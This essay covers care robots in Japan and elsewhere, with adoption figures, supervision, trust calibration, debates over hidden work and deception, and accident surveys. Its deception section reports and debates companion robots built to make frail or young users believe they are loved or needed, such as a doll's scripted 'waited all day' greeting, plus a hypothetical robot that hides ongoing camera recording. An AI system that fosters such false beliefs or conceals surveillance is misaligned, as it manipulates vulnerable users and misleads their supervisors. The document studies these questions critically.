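# What caregiving robot deployments show about trust in autonomous helpers and how to supervise them

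## Care robots, where they work and who watches them

A care robot is a machine that senses, decides and acts to help a person who needs care, or the worker who cares for them. Most of the people it helps are old and frail, and some are children. Researchers have tried care robots in residential care for more than twenty years. *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Tunis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 73 publications, the oldest from 2002. Companies and public agencies have since put the robots into private homes, often with no trained person present. The robots do part of their work without direction, and many of their users cannot tell when something has gone wrong. Their record is therefore some of the best evidence on how far to trust an autonomous helper and who should supervise it.

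Much of that evidence comes from Japan, where 29.3% of the population was 65 or older in 2024 and the government expects to need about 570,000 more care workers in 2040 than the country had in 2022. Prefectures began to subsidise care robots in 2015. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), an economic study of Japanese nursing homes, reports that by 2017 the subsidies typically covered half the price of each robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures offered them.

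### What counts as a care robot

The three conditions in the definition come from the Japanese government. In 2006 a study group at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) defined a robot as an intelligent mechanical system with sensors, a control system and a drive. The ministry repeated this definition in a presentation on care and medical robots, *介護・医療分野でのロボット開発・活用の状況と今後の展開* (2019). Kumamoto Prefecture's one-page guide, *介護ロボットとは*, defines a robot more simply, as something that senses information, judges and acts, and a care robot as one that supports the user's independence or lightens the carer's load.

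Officials read the third condition loosely. A sensor under a mattress that alerts a nurse's phone doesn't move anything, but Kumamoto lists monitoring sensors among its examples, and the national surveys count them too. A call button doesn't meet the definition because it doesn't sense or decide anything until somebody presses it.

Academic reviewers often define care robots differently. Trainum and colleagues excluded sensor systems without a robot body, "smart" walkers and transfer devices from their review. Of the 69 separate studies they included, 87% concerned robots for company and social contact, whereas Japanese nursing homes mostly buy monitoring robots. The research literature and the Japanese statistics therefore often cover different machines, though both call them care robots.

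In June 2024, METI and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW) replaced "care robot" with "care technology" in their list of priority fields (*ロボット技術の介護利用における重点分野の改訂について*, 2024). The new list has nine fields and took effect in April 2025. Japanese headline figures for "care technology" can now include record-keeping software and staff intercoms, so they are much higher than the figures for robots.

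### The main kinds

Transfer aids help a carer move someone from bed to a wheelchair or toilet. Some are powered braces the carer wears to reduce the load on the lower back. Others stand on the floor and supply some or all of the lifting force. Gifu Prefecture's *「ロボット技術の介護利用における重点分野」の定義* requires that one carer be able to put on and take off the wearable kind alone, and operate the floor-standing kind from start to finish. A carer is therefore present for the whole movement and can stop it.

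Frail people use mobility aids themselves. The outdoor type is a motorised walking frame that pushes uphill and brakes downhill. Indoor types help someone stand, sit or get to the toilet. The user may be alone when the machine responds wrongly to a slope or a step.

A monitoring robot is a system of sensors, such as bed pads, cameras or wall sensors, that monitors a bed, a room or a home and alerts a person when a resident has left the bed or fallen, or seems about to. It doesn't touch anyone, so it can do little direct harm. The danger is that it fails to send an alert when a resident needs help.

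Companion robots offer conversation, company and reminders. The most studied is PARO, a robotic seal, which appears in 22 of the 69 studies in the Trainum review. Newer models, such as ElliQ and Hyodol, can talk. ElliQ, a tabletop device from Intuition Robotics, checks in on its owner, suggests activities and places video calls. Hyodol, a soft doll from a South Korean company of the same name, combines ChatGPT with scripted lines and reminds its owner about meals and medicine. A companion robot can fail by saying the wrong thing or by leaving out a reminder.

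Mobile robots with an arm are the rarest type of care robot in homes. The Stretch line from the American company Hello Robot has a telescoping arm and gripper on a wheeled base. *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes a Stretch 4 in Durham, New Hampshire. A University of New Hampshire laboratory is testing it with Brian Marquis, who has dementia, and his wife Brenda. Several times a day, the robot rolls out of the hallway to prompt him to exercise, eat lunch or drink water, which are jobs that companion robots also do. The arm adds risks, because a robot that fetches a glass can drop it or knock someone over. A person elsewhere may take over the controls of such a robot, which engineers call teleoperation.

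### How many are in use

In 2016, 17.6% of Japanese nursing homes in a national survey had a robot of any type. A year later, 26% of the 857 homes that Eggleston and colleagues analysed had one. The latest official figures come from an autumn 2025 survey, which the health ministry (MHLW) summarised in its briefing slides, *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026). These figures cover a broader group of residential and overnight-stay services, including group homes for people with dementia.

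| Kind of robot | Nursing homes in 2017, from Eggleston and colleagues | Residential and overnight services in 2025, from MHLW |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 14.9% | 47.2% |
| Transfer aid | 7.7% | 15.8% |
| Mobility aid | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Communication | 2.8% | 2.9% |

The columns are not exactly comparable, because the 2017 figure for mobility aids includes help with toileting and bathing, which the ministry now counts separately. Also, about a third of the services that received the 2025 questionnaire answered it (6,875 of 19,606), according to MHLW's *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026). Still, the gap between monitoring and everything else is too large for those differences to explain. In the ministry's own series, monitoring rose from 30.0% to 47.2% in three years. Talking and pet-like robots, which get much of the attention in research journals and newspapers, are in about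 one facility in 35.

The Experience Life magazine column *Can Robots Rescue Our Nursing Homes?* gives a much higher figure, with almost three-quarters of Japanese nursing homes using robots in 2022. That figure comes from 265 homes that answered two rounds of a researchers' survey, according to *Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee Retention* on the trade site I Advance Senior Care. Homes with robots had more reason to answer both rounds, so the ministry's figures are safer to rely on.

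Homes that have monitoring robots also tend to have far fewer robots than residents. A Cato Institute research brief by the economists behind that survey gives an average of 7.7 monitoring robots per home in 2020. The custodial homes in the 2017 sample had 62 residents on average. Some systems cover several beds, but in many homes most residents must have slept unmonitored, and staff had to remember which ones.

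Outside institutions, the numbers are smaller and the sources weaker. Hyodol's maker says about 14,500 of its dolls are in use in South Korea, according to a June 2026 AFP report in The Star, *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). That count combines dolls owned by individuals, rented out by local governments and kept in nursing homes. New York State's Office for the Aging gives ElliQ to older residents, and more than 300 people had one in September 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026) put the number at roughly 750 of about 900 planned units, citing an Associated Press count of uncertain date. Simpler machines have spread further. The same office had given out more than 31,000 animatronic cats and dogs by July 2024, as Herndon reported in *Paws-itive Companions*.

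### Who can step in

A robot's supervisor is the person expected to notice its errors and able to stop or correct it. Whether a robot has a supervisor, and how quickly that person can reach the room, depends more on where the robot is used than on the robot itself.

In a care home, the supervisor is a worker on shift. Japanese rules require at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents. That ratio counts staff on the payroll, and far fewer are in the building at night, but someone is still awake and on duty. If a bed sensor fails to report a fall, a worker on her rounds will find the resident and know that the sensor missed it. The ministry lets some homes drop to 0.9 workers per three residents if they use several such technologies. Because the equipment will sometimes fail, it requires these homes to check regularly for faults, have staff who live close enough to come in during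 an emergency, and keep visiting the rooms of residents who need it.

An older person living alone has no staff nearby, so supervision has to be remote, with someone watching the robot's alerts, logs or camera from elsewhere and stepping in when needed. One ElliQ owner in New York, a recent widow, fell and called out. The device picked up her voice and dialled a neighbour, then her daughter in another state. She was shaken but unhurt. The device worked as intended, but help still depended on the neighbour being at home, because the daughter could only have telephoned someone else. Many Hyodol owners have a welfare worker who, with their consent, sees their answers about sleep, mood, meals and pain, which is more useful for noticing a slow decline than for responding to a fall.

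Distance can also make it unclear who is in charge. In one care-home study in the Trainum review, the worry was that relatives using a telepresence robot (a screen and camera on wheels) would respond to an emergency in place of the staff on site. Someone in the same home may not be able to help quickly either. Brenda Marquis lives with her husband and the robot that prompts him, but she uses a motorised wheelchair and has disabilities of her own.

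In a family with a child, the supervisor is a parent, who is usually close by and can take the robot away, unlike an older person's daughter who lives in another state. But parents have no shifts, no training and no colleague to take over, and a companion robot is useful to them largely because it occupies the child while they do something else. When the likely error is something the robot says, only somebody within earshot will catch it, unless the product keeps a record that the parent reads afterwards.

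### Trust, and what it takes to get it right

For supervision, the trust that matters is reliance, meaning what people do or stop doing because they expect the robot to do its job. People overtrust a robot when they rely on it more than its reliability or abilities justify, and undertrust it when they leave it unused even though it would be useful. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how well the robot performs the task at hand.

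Suppose a fall detector catches 90% of the 100 falls a care home has each year. The falls are spread evenly across eight-hour nights, and a carer who responds to an alert reaches the room at once. An overtrusting carer acts as if the detector caught every fall and stops doing rounds. Help comes immediately after 90 falls, but after the other ten the resident lies on the floor until morning, four hours on average. An undertrusting carer ignores the alerts and does a round every hour, so residents wait half an hour on average after all 100 falls. A carer with calibrated trust answers every alert and also does a round every two hours. Help then comes immediately after 90 falls and within an hour on average after the other ten, with half as many rounds as the undertrusting carer does.

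Averaged over all 100 falls, the wait is 24 minutes with overtrust, 30 minutes with undertrust and 6 minutes with calibrated trust. Overtrust has a slightly shorter average wait than undertrust, but the average doesn't show that all of its harm falls on the ten people the detector missed.

A single percentage is also a poor guide to how far to trust a detector. Suppose five in six falls happen beside the bed, where the detector catches 98%, and the rest happen in the bathroom, where it catches half. The overall rate is still 90%, but more than eight in ten of the missed falls are in the bathroom. A carer who knows this can rely on the detector at the bedside and check on anyone who goes to the bathroom. False alarms lower trust. A carer who has run to a dozen of them in one night will walk to the next alert, however good the detector is at catching real falls.

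People learn how much to trust a care robot from feedback, and how much feedback they get depends on the setting. A care-home worker who finds a resident on the floor when the sensor has sent no alert learns that the sensor can miss falls. A daughter in another state who sees no alert cannot tell a quiet night from a missed fall. She hears about the robot's successes as they happen and about its failures late, if at all, so her trust will tend to rise. A robot's appearance influences people before they get any feedback. Hello Robot's chief executive, Aaron Edsinger, told the Associated Press that a humanoid shape would set expectations very high and that the company's Stretch robot is deliberately plain.

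Dementia interferes with nearly every step of this learning. To adjust their trust, users have to notice that a reminder was wrong, connect the mistake with the machine, and remember it the next day. A man who cannot recall whether he took his morning pills cannot tell whether a robot's reminder to take them is wrong. Researchers also have trouble finding out what such users think. In the review by Trainum and colleagues, 27 studies (39%) included people with cognitive impairment, and in three studies the researchers had to rely on someone else's judgement of a participant's pain or quality of life. Trainum and colleagues also found that older adults in two studies felt an unwanted responsibility for a robot that seemed to depend on them. Some makers deliberately encourage this impression. Hyodol's designer gave the doll a dependent, grandchild-like character, and in one scripted greeting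 the doll says it has waited all day for its owner to return.

Young children may have excellent memories, but they have little idea of what a machine can know, and they readily treat a talking toy as alive. A four-year-old who hears a wrong answer in a friendly voice has little reason to doubt it. An adult has to question what the robot says on the child's behalf, as a carer does for the man with the pills. That adult needs to know where the robot tends to go wrong and be near enough to notice when it does.

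## Three views of what the deployments have shown

People who have run or studied care robots draw three lessons from the past twenty years. Officials and manufacturers mostly make the tool argument, that a robot with a few fixed jobs and a person supervising it is safe and relieves a shortage of carers. Several ethnographers and labour researchers make the hidden-work argument, that robots need so much looking after that they move work onto staff, and that they displace human contact residents depend on. The deception argument comes from philosophers, psychologists and some computer scientists. They hold that very frail or very young users cannot judge what a robot is, so makers win their trust by deceiving them, and that supervision cannot fix this.

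### The tool argument

The tool argument starts with people who get help too late or not at all. Brian and Brenda Marquis, the New Hampshire couple with the Stretch robot, turned to robots because they could not recruit enough home carers. ABC News attributes the American shortage of home aides to low wages, high turnover and demanding workloads. Patients in institutions can also wait too long for help. *Granny and the robots* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) retells a case from a British parliamentary report in which a woman visiting her husband in hospital found him almost in tears after he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. The nurse told her not to worry, as the staff would have changed the sheets. The Sharkeys have many objections to care robots, but they accept that a robotic wheelchair that came when a patient called could prevent such incidents. They add that some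 people might prefer a machine to a person for help with toileting or bathing.

The argument depends on three more premises. The first is that a robot with only a few jobs can do them reliably, because its makers can work out in advance how each one might go wrong. The second is that a supervisor can catch the remaining failures. The third is that a plain machine doesn't lead people to expect more than it can do. If all three are true, refusing to use such robots leaves people without help for no good reason.

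*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) studies a planned nursing-home robot with a short list of tasks. The robot has to accept an errand, find a resident, remind them of a therapy appointment, guide them there, keep in contact on the way and hand them over at the therapy room. A therapist is waiting there and will soon notice if the resident doesn't arrive.

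*Granny and the robots* describes an even better example, though the system has no robot body. Engineers fitted out a home for one man with dementia after recording his habits and consulting his daughter and care workers. If he left the cooker or the taps on, the system turned them off, but he could override it. When he got out of bed at night, the system turned on the toilet light and a voice suggested he go there. If he went near the front door, he heard a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. The system alerted staff in the building only if he ignored the recording and left. His sleep and continence improved. The system had only a few functions, left him in control of most of them, and called a person when its prompts failed.

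Japan relaxes its staffing requirements for care homes that use monitoring technology, but it doesn't let them rely on the sensors alone. The policy is therefore based on the premise about supervisors.

One argument for a plain machine is physical safety, since a humanoid that trips can fall on someone who can't get out of the way. The other argument, that people won't overtrust a plain-looking machine, has less support. The Marquises' robot has googly eyes on its screen, and they call it Robbie. Momotaz Begum, the computer scientist whose laboratory runs the trial, asked focus groups of older adults in memory-care units what kind of robot they would like at home, and many preferred one that looked like a pet. She told the Associated Press that her team has since learned that the look doesn't matter. If she is right, a plain shell may not do much to limit trust.

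Supporters used to promise much more than this. In 2009 Motoki Korenaga, an official at Japan's trade ministry, spoke of safety rules for robot nurses that would be serving older people within five years. Japanese homes ended up buying mostly bed sensors. In Asia Times, Giulia De Togni, who researches care robots in Japan, describes a Tokyo laboratory where engineers had spent several weeks testing whether a humanoid could lift a mannequin out of bed. They had repeated the test hundreds of times, with mixed results. Elsewhere she watched engineers clear the floor, adjust the lighting and stand ready to step in. In some cases a person remotely controlled some or all of the robot's actions. The tool argument covers only machines with few functions, so this evidence doesn't refute it, but the argument doesn't support robot nurses either.

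New York's Office for the Aging has in effect extended the argument to loneliness by giving older residents ElliQ devices and animatronic pets. The best evidence for robots of this type concerns PARO, the robotic seal. In *The Paro seal robot*, Sharkey and Wood describe a randomised trial with 40 residents of a retirement home. One group had sessions with PARO while the other went on bus trips, played bingo or did crafts, and loneliness fell significantly in the PARO group compared with the other. Residents also talked to each other more when PARO was in the room than when the home's dog was. The comparison was fair, and better than the earlier PARO studies, several of which the robot's inventor or his colleagues carried out. But an activities organiser led the sessions, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of a robot alone in a flat with its owner.

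### The hidden-work argument

The ethnographer James Wright did 18 months of fieldwork in Japan between 2016 and 2020, part of it in a care home he calls Sakura. He concluded in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) that robots "alone cannot yet deliver on the promise of solving care crises". *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024), a robotics researcher's review of the book, summarizes Wright's main finding as "robots demand care too".

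In a care home, care workers have to fetch, charge, clean and fix the robots and explain them to confused residents. The robots also take over tasks during which workers and residents would have talked. At Sakura, staff had to move a lifting robot called Hug into place before every lift, and using it cut into the joking and gossip that normally go with helping someone out of bed. Residents lose company, and workers lose a part of the job they value while their workload grows. On this view, care homes should respond to a shortage of carers by hiring and keeping carers rather than by buying robots.

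The premise about contact is older than Wright's book. In *In the hands of machines?*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow (2006) point out that many frail people have regular contact only with those who lift, wash and feed them or clean their rooms. In their view, even cleaning provides contact that matters. When a woman tells a cleaner where she wants her armchair, she has a conversation with someone who treats her wishes as important. A robot might put the chair in the same place, but she would not have had that conversation or had her wishes recognized by another person.

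Newer robots still need staff to look after them. Guatri, in *The Robot Helps, But It's Not the Same as Someone Staying*, interviewed Lin Mei, who has worked in elderly care in Hangzhou for nearly a decade and now ends each shift by charging devices, reconnecting failed systems and checking alerts. Mei described a robot reporting that a resident had not taken her medicine, which Mei already knew from the way the woman was sitting. Her account shows how an accurate alert can be useless to a carer who knows the resident well, though one worker's account cannot show how many hours the machines add or save. According to Wright, care workers often sense small changes in how a resident behaves before a health crisis, which no robot on sale or in development can do.

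Supporters of robots reply that computer vision and language processing also took decades to become practical, and that prices will fall as more robots are made. Hundt accepts that better motors, batteries and algorithms could meet some of Wright's complaints. But later improvements don't excuse the faults of the robot a home has just bought. Hundt also thinks the demographic case for robots is partly a way of raising research money, and cites a study that found that argument in 30% of papers across leading robotics publications. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of human-machine relations whom Guatri interviewed, asks whether there are too few carers because employers don't offer decent wages or job security.

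Critics say that robots save no labour, and also that owners will use them to cut staff. Together, the two complaints form a dilemma. A robot that saves no labour does nothing for the shortage, but if it does save labour, a home short of money will employ fewer workers rather than give residents more time. Sparrow and Sparrow thought such cuts inevitable, because staff accounted for 75–80% of operating costs in Australia's high-care homes. Japan's concession already permits a small cut, from 20 care workers and nurses to 18 in a home with 60 residents.

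Requiring homes to keep their staff hours when they buy robots would resolve the dilemma. Sparrow and Sparrow accept robots for lifting, turning and carrying trays on this condition, but they doubt that anyone will meet it. Payroll records could show whether homes do. Economists who surveyed Japanese homes have found robots associated with better staff retention, which is not what one would expect if the hidden-work argument were right.

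Hundt agrees with most of Wright's book but thinks it is unfair to PARO. One resident at Sakura, whom Wright calls Ito, had dementia and was fond of animals. She wanted to eat with PARO and take it back to her room, and she spoke to people less often. Some staff thought the seal was good for her, while others worried that it was making her dementia worse. Hundt objects that Wright describes Ito's behaviour without examining how things looked to her. Ito may have found the common room too loud and used PARO as an acceptable reason to leave, in which case taking the seal away and pressing her to socialise would have removed a source of relief. Hundt has no evidence for this, and goes rather far in discussing undiagnosed autism in residents nobody has assessed. Still, the hidden-work argument depends on a judgement about which human contact matters, and in Ito's case the staff and Wright made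 that judgement for her.

### The deception argument

Sparrow and Sparrow have a further objection, which would stand even if robots saved labour and no home cut its staff. It runs roughly like this:

1. Robots cannot love, befriend or feel concern for anyone, and won't be able to in the foreseeable future.
2. If a robot makes someone feel cared for, that person nearly always has a false belief about it, perhaps an unconscious one.
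3. People want to be cared for, and not just to believe that they are, so the false belief doesn't give them what they want.
4. Anyone who sets out to create such a belief is manipulating the user, even if the aim is to make the user happy.
5. It is therefore wrong to put a robot in a role where it can succeed only if its users have such beliefs.

Sparrow and Sparrow support the first premise by arguing that tears or a held hand count as care only when they come from a creature that knows what it is to suffer and die. The third premise comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would give people a convincing illusion of a better life. Most people would refuse to live in it, which suggests that they care about how things are as well as how things feel. False beliefs also hinder action, since a widow who thinks her robot is a friend has less reason to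 telephone a real one.

On this account, supervision doesn't help, because the robot is working as designed and there is no error to catch. The supervisor may even have to join in the deception. The Tampere University blog post *Emotional wellbeing sealed with deception* describes a therapist who offered PARO to a restless patient as someone who "wanted to see you". The patient relaxed, then asked whether PARO had really wanted to, and the therapist said yes. An honest answer might have taken away the comfort the therapist was there to provide.

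Supervisors can be deceived too. Coeckelbergh (2018) summarises the Sharkeys' argument that deceiving a child with a robot nanny becomes harmful when it draws the child into a false relationship and leads the parents to overestimate the robot, whereas a puppeteer's illusion harms nobody. *Granny and the robots* raises the same worry about adult children, who may tell each other, "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to". A remote supervisor who believes this will check less often, so the deception weakens the supervision that the tool argument relies on.

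The people who receive companion robots are also those most inclined to see them as alive. Sharkey and Wood cite experiments in which people who were made to feel lonely attributed more human qualities to nonhuman things. Public agencies give companion robots specifically to lonely people.

Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who has studied people's relationships with machines since the 1980s, worries less about false belief than about what people come to accept from each other. In the London Review of Books (2006) she describes a woman in a nursing home outside Boston who sat with PARO after her son had broken off contact. She also asked children whether people ought to know if a robot had replaced a live turtle, and found it unsettling that several said not really. Turkle (2007) traces the problem to Eliza, a 1960s computer program that was among the first to present itself as something to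 have a relationship with. In *Robot Companions* (2014) she describes how people first accept a robot as better than nothing and end up thinking it better than anything. By 2023 she was warning about AI chatbots in the same terms, saying in a speech that "we have come to expect more from technology and less from each other" (Harvard Gazette, *Why virtual isn’t actual, especially when it comes to friends*, 2023).

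Turkle worries that a machine friend offers children "the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship", so that they get less practice in empathy. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, quote this and add that a child who spends a lot of time with a robot that always listens and agrees may come to prefer it to other children. Their evidence about babies comes from Romanian orphanages and from experiments in which infant monkeys grew up with dummies of wire or cloth. Those infants had no parent at all, so their situation was very different from that of a toddler with a talking toy, and the Sharkeys call these risks speculative. Their point about competence is stronger. A robot minding a child would have to tell whether a child with scissors is starting a craft project or about to poke them into a toaster. A parent who thinks a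 friendly robot can tell the difference may leave the child alone with it.

### Whether comfort needs a false belief

Most replies to the deception argument dispute its second premise. Sharkey and Wood describe a man with dementia who clearly enjoyed PARO and talked to it about pets he had owned, but who also told it that "whoever made you was very clever". PARO's European distributors require buyers to take training that tells them to call it a seal robot and not a real animal. Talking to a machine also need not mean believing that it listens, since people without dementia plead with their cars and few of them think the car can hear them.

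Some of the benefit comes from other people, so it doesn't depend on what the user believes about the robot. *Granny and the robots* mentions an 84-year-old man who talked to his children much more after he began using AIBO, Sony's robot dog, because it gave them all something to talk about. The Sharkeys concluded in 2012 that condemning companion robots for deception "oversimplifies the issue".

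Other writers dispute what deception is. Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, define it as the intentional creation of false beliefs. PARO can comfort people without anyone trying to convince them that it is a real seal, so by this definition using it that way deceives no one. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, argues that a robot's show of affection is usually not deceptive at all. Nobody can observe another mind directly, so behaviour is the best evidence anyone has that a spouse or a dog feels affection. A robot that behaves affectionately in a complete and consistent way gives its owner the same sort of evidence. Danaher thinks the serious wrong is concealment, which he calls betrayal, as when a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording.

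A different defence is that human carers often use white lies and misdirection themselves, as Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023) note in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*. The recording of the daughter's voice at the front door was arguably misdirection, and it helped her father to sleep.

Critics of companion robots have answers to most of this. Sparrow and Sparrow argue in a footnote that someone who knows what a robot is may enjoy it, but only as one enjoys an interesting view from a window, and that it won't improve that person's life much or for long. The PARO trial is some evidence against this, since the robot reduced loneliness more than activities such as bingo and bus trips did, and a view from a window probably wouldn't have. But the trial can't settle the question, because a drop in loneliness doesn't show whether a resident thinks the seal is a clever toy or a pet that loves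 her. A robot's novelty can also wear off. *Granny and the robots* quotes the director of a Japanese care home who said stuffed animals were more popular than ifbot, a talking robot. Residents liked ifbot for about a month, and it then stood in a corner for most of two years.

Sparrow's second answer, in *Robots in aged care* (2015), is that welfare has objective parts as well as happiness. On this view, someone cared for only by robots may be cheerful but still lack recognition and respect. This answer doesn't depend on anyone holding a false belief, so it is hard to refute with evidence about mood. However, it is a weaker objection to a robot that someone uses for an hour a day between visits from people.

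Sharkey and Sharkey reply to Sorell and Draper that deception doesn't require intent. Some people with dementia come to believe that an ordinary baby doll is a real baby and give up their own bed for it, although its makers only meant to produce a toy. The Sharkeys argue that a deception is wrong because of the harm it leads to. This claim is weaker than Sparrow and Sparrow's but more useful to anyone supervising a robot, because harm can show up in a person's behavior. A daughter can notice that her mother has stopped seeing friends, or has followed bad advice from the robot, without knowing what her mother believes about the robot.

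Danaher's reply does not adequately cover the users for whom the deception argument is strongest. His test requires affection that is complete and consistent, and the user has to be able to check for both. The Hyodol doll tells its owner it has waited all day but shows few other signs of having noticed the time. An alert adult would see through this in a week, whereas a four-year-old or someone with moderate dementia might never do so. The comparison with human white lies has a similar weakness. A carer chooses a lie for one person on one occasion, sees how the person reacts and can answer for it afterwards, but a scripted line goes out to every owner of the product.

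Telling users the truth about a robot may not do much to change how they see it, either. In a study that *Granny and the robots* cites, researchers showed children the machinery inside two MIT robots and explained how it worked. The children still regarded the robots as "sort of alive" and capable of being friends. Defenders of companion robots can take this as a sign that honesty doesn't spoil the pleasure, while critics can take it as a sign that a warning label won't protect anyone.

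The broad deception argument, that nearly all comfort from robots rests on delusion, looks wrong. The man who admired PARO's maker is a counterexample, and so are the families who talk more because a robot dog is in the room. A narrower version still holds. Some users cannot tell what they are dealing with, and the people responsible for them may misjudge it too. A supervisor who watches only for malfunctions will miss both problems.

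### Common ground and disputed facts

The three camps agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Hardly anyone thinks robots should replace human carers altogether. Everyone De Togni interviewed in Japan rejected the idea, including developers of the technology. She expects the public to accept aids for lifting, mobility and routine monitoring most readily. Sparrow and Sparrow would allow lifting aids if staff hours stayed the same. Wright criticised Hug for its size, its handling and its effect on conversation, but he acknowledges that later robots may do better.

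They also agree that the people who will live with a robot should have a say in it. Begum consulted focus groups, and Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed residents, therapists and relatives. Hundt wants disabled people involved throughout. Sparrow and Sparrow propose a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample of older people would question both roboticists and their critics at length before voting. They insist that it would be unfair to ask people only whether they would prefer a robot to nobody, because society could also pay for more human care, or for shorter visits by a person.

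Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides compare robots with different things. Supporters of the tool argument compare a robot with the help a person is getting now, which for Brenda Marquis was not enough. Critics compare it with the care that the same money and effort might provide. Turkle's *Alone Together* (2011) describes nursing-home residents who could choose to talk to a robot or a researcher. Most chose the researcher, but the researchers went home when the study ended. Both comparisons are legitimate. A family deciding what to do this month needs the supporters' comparison, while a ministry planning for 2040 needs both.

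The rest of the disagreement is about facts:

- How often do care robots harm people? The tool argument assumes that serious incidents are rare. A low count supports it only if somebody would have recorded the incidents that did happen, including missed alerts and bad advice.
- Do robots reduce the total amount of human work, once charging, false alarms and repairs are included? If they do, it also matters whether residents or owners get the hours saved.
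- Do users and supervisors rely on robots more than they should, and does experience correct them? The deception argument predicts that the frailest users, and relatives at a distance, will be the slowest to learn.
- Can regulation make up for what users cannot judge? Sharkey and Sharkey would ban robots from sensitive uses, such as the care of small children and vulnerable old people, until manufacturers show that they do more good than harm, much as drug companies must. Japan instead attaches conditions to how homes staff and check the technology.
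- Do the lessons carry over to a general-purpose agent, an AI system that carries out open-ended instructions with many tools or a robot body? The tool argument is the most exposed here, because its case for safety depends on a short list of functions. A supervisor can learn the six ways in which an escort robot's errand might fail, but nobody can draw up such a list for a machine that will attempt whatever its owner asks.

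## How often care robots harm people and how much goes unrecorded

The tool argument depends on serious incidents being rare. The best evidence on this is a survey that the Mitsubishi Research Institute, a think tank, carried out for Japan's health ministry (MHLW) in late 2020. The institute mailed questionnaires to 1,517 facilities that had care robots according to public funding records, and 639 replied. Just over half of the respondents were nursing homes.

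Twenty-nine facilities (4.5%) had at least one robot-related accident in the previous year, and 89 (13.9%) had at least one near miss. An event counted as an accident if someone saw a doctor because of it. A fall that bruised a resident's hip counted as a near miss if she didn't see a doctor, so some of the near misses may well have hurt people.

### The accident rate in care facilities

Of the 29 facilities with accidents, 25 reported how many they had, averaging 2.88 each, or 72 in total. Seventy-six facilities reported how many near misses they had, averaging 4.86 each, or about 369 in total, which is roughly five for every accident. The 72 accidents come to about one a year for every eight of the 592 facilities that answered the question.

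Most of the accidents happened in fewer than half of the facilities. The median was one, so at least 13 of the 25 facilities had exactly one accident, and the remaining 12 or fewer averaged about five or more. A facility with five accidents may have a badly designed robot, many robots or a manager who records every accident, and the published figures don't show which.

The figures also don't give a rate per robot or per resident, since a facility with one bed sensor counts the same as a facility with sixty. The questionnaire asked facilities to classify up to three recent events by type, such as a fall, a trapped limb, a false alert or a missed alert, and by cause. The listed causes included overconfidence in the device. Those answers would be very useful, but Mitsubishi published no totals for them. It reported only that most of the near misses it collected involved monitoring robots, which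 are also the most common type of robot.

The 4.5% figure could overstate the harm that robots cause, because facilities reported accidents connected with a robot's use, and in some of these the robot may have worked as intended. Mitsubishi also wrote a handbook of near misses based on the survey and interviews. In one example, a monitoring robot sent an alert and a carer went to the room, but the resident had already lost her balance and fallen; without the sensor, she might have lain there longer.

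The true share could be higher or lower than this figure because some facilities didn't reply. If none of them had an accident, the true share would be 1.9%. But facilities that had accidents may have been the least likely to reply, and 47 facilities that replied left the accident question blank.

### Harm by movement and harm by a missed alert

A single harm rate for all care robots mixes two kinds of harm that have little in common. Harm from movement comes mostly from transfer and mobility aids, while harm from missed alerts comes mostly from monitoring robots.

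Most of the harm by movement that Mitsubishi heard about in interviews at six facilities was minor. Residents who weren't fully on a transfer aid nearly slid off it. After one home changed to lower beds, its transfer aid no longer fitted under them, but some staff tried to use it anyway. At another, a worker noticed that a screw had come out, and staff now tighten the screws twice a week, whenever they charge the machine. In all these cases, a carer standing beside the robot could see the problem.

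Powered walking frames are more worrying, because there may be no carer beside the user. The Techno-Aids Association (テクノエイド協会), a foundation that collects accident reports for the health ministry, describes one frame that stopped suddenly on a gravel path and another that braked sharply when its user turned onto a steep downhill stretch. Both frames may have been working as designed. Many models stop on rough ground and brake automatically when they detect a slope, and these safety features can cause a fall if they surprise the user.

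The worst event in the Mitsubishi interviews was a missed alert. About two weeks after a home introduced its monitoring system, staff who were still unused to the buttons failed to start it. They noticed too late, and a resident fell and broke a bone. The home also concluded that it had chosen the wrong room for the system, because staff took too long to get there after an alert.

Other failures came close to this. One home had set the alert to arrive about five minutes late, and a carer found the resident already standing. A worker running with a phone in a pocket pressed the volume button by accident and didn't hear the next alert. Once or twice, staff saw a resident safely in bed on a video feed and were reassured, but the picture was lagging and the resident was already walking or on the floor.

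The causes described in the Techno-Aids reports are ordinary. Between April 2023 and March 2025, the association's tally reached 456 accidents and near misses with care equipment of every kind. Forty of them involved systems that detect when someone with dementia gets up or wanders off. Eight of the 40 resembled a case in which somebody had moved a sensor mat from beside the bed and not put it back. The resident, who couldn't use a call button, got up unaided and nearly fell. Six resembled a case in which the link between the mat and the nurse call system was off, so staff noticed late that a resident was wandering. Some facilities said they had never switched the link on for a new resident.

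In two of the association's other cases, staff dismissed a signal. In one, a sensor that reads heartbeat and breathing showed a resident as out of bed. A worker saw from the doorway that he was in bed, assumed the reading was an error and didn't go in. This type of sensor reports an empty bed when it detects no pulse or breathing, so the same reading can mean that the person in the bed has died. In the other case, a visitor kept setting off the sensor in one room and staff stopped responding. The receiver could handle only one call at a time, so they were slow to learn that somebody in another room had got up.

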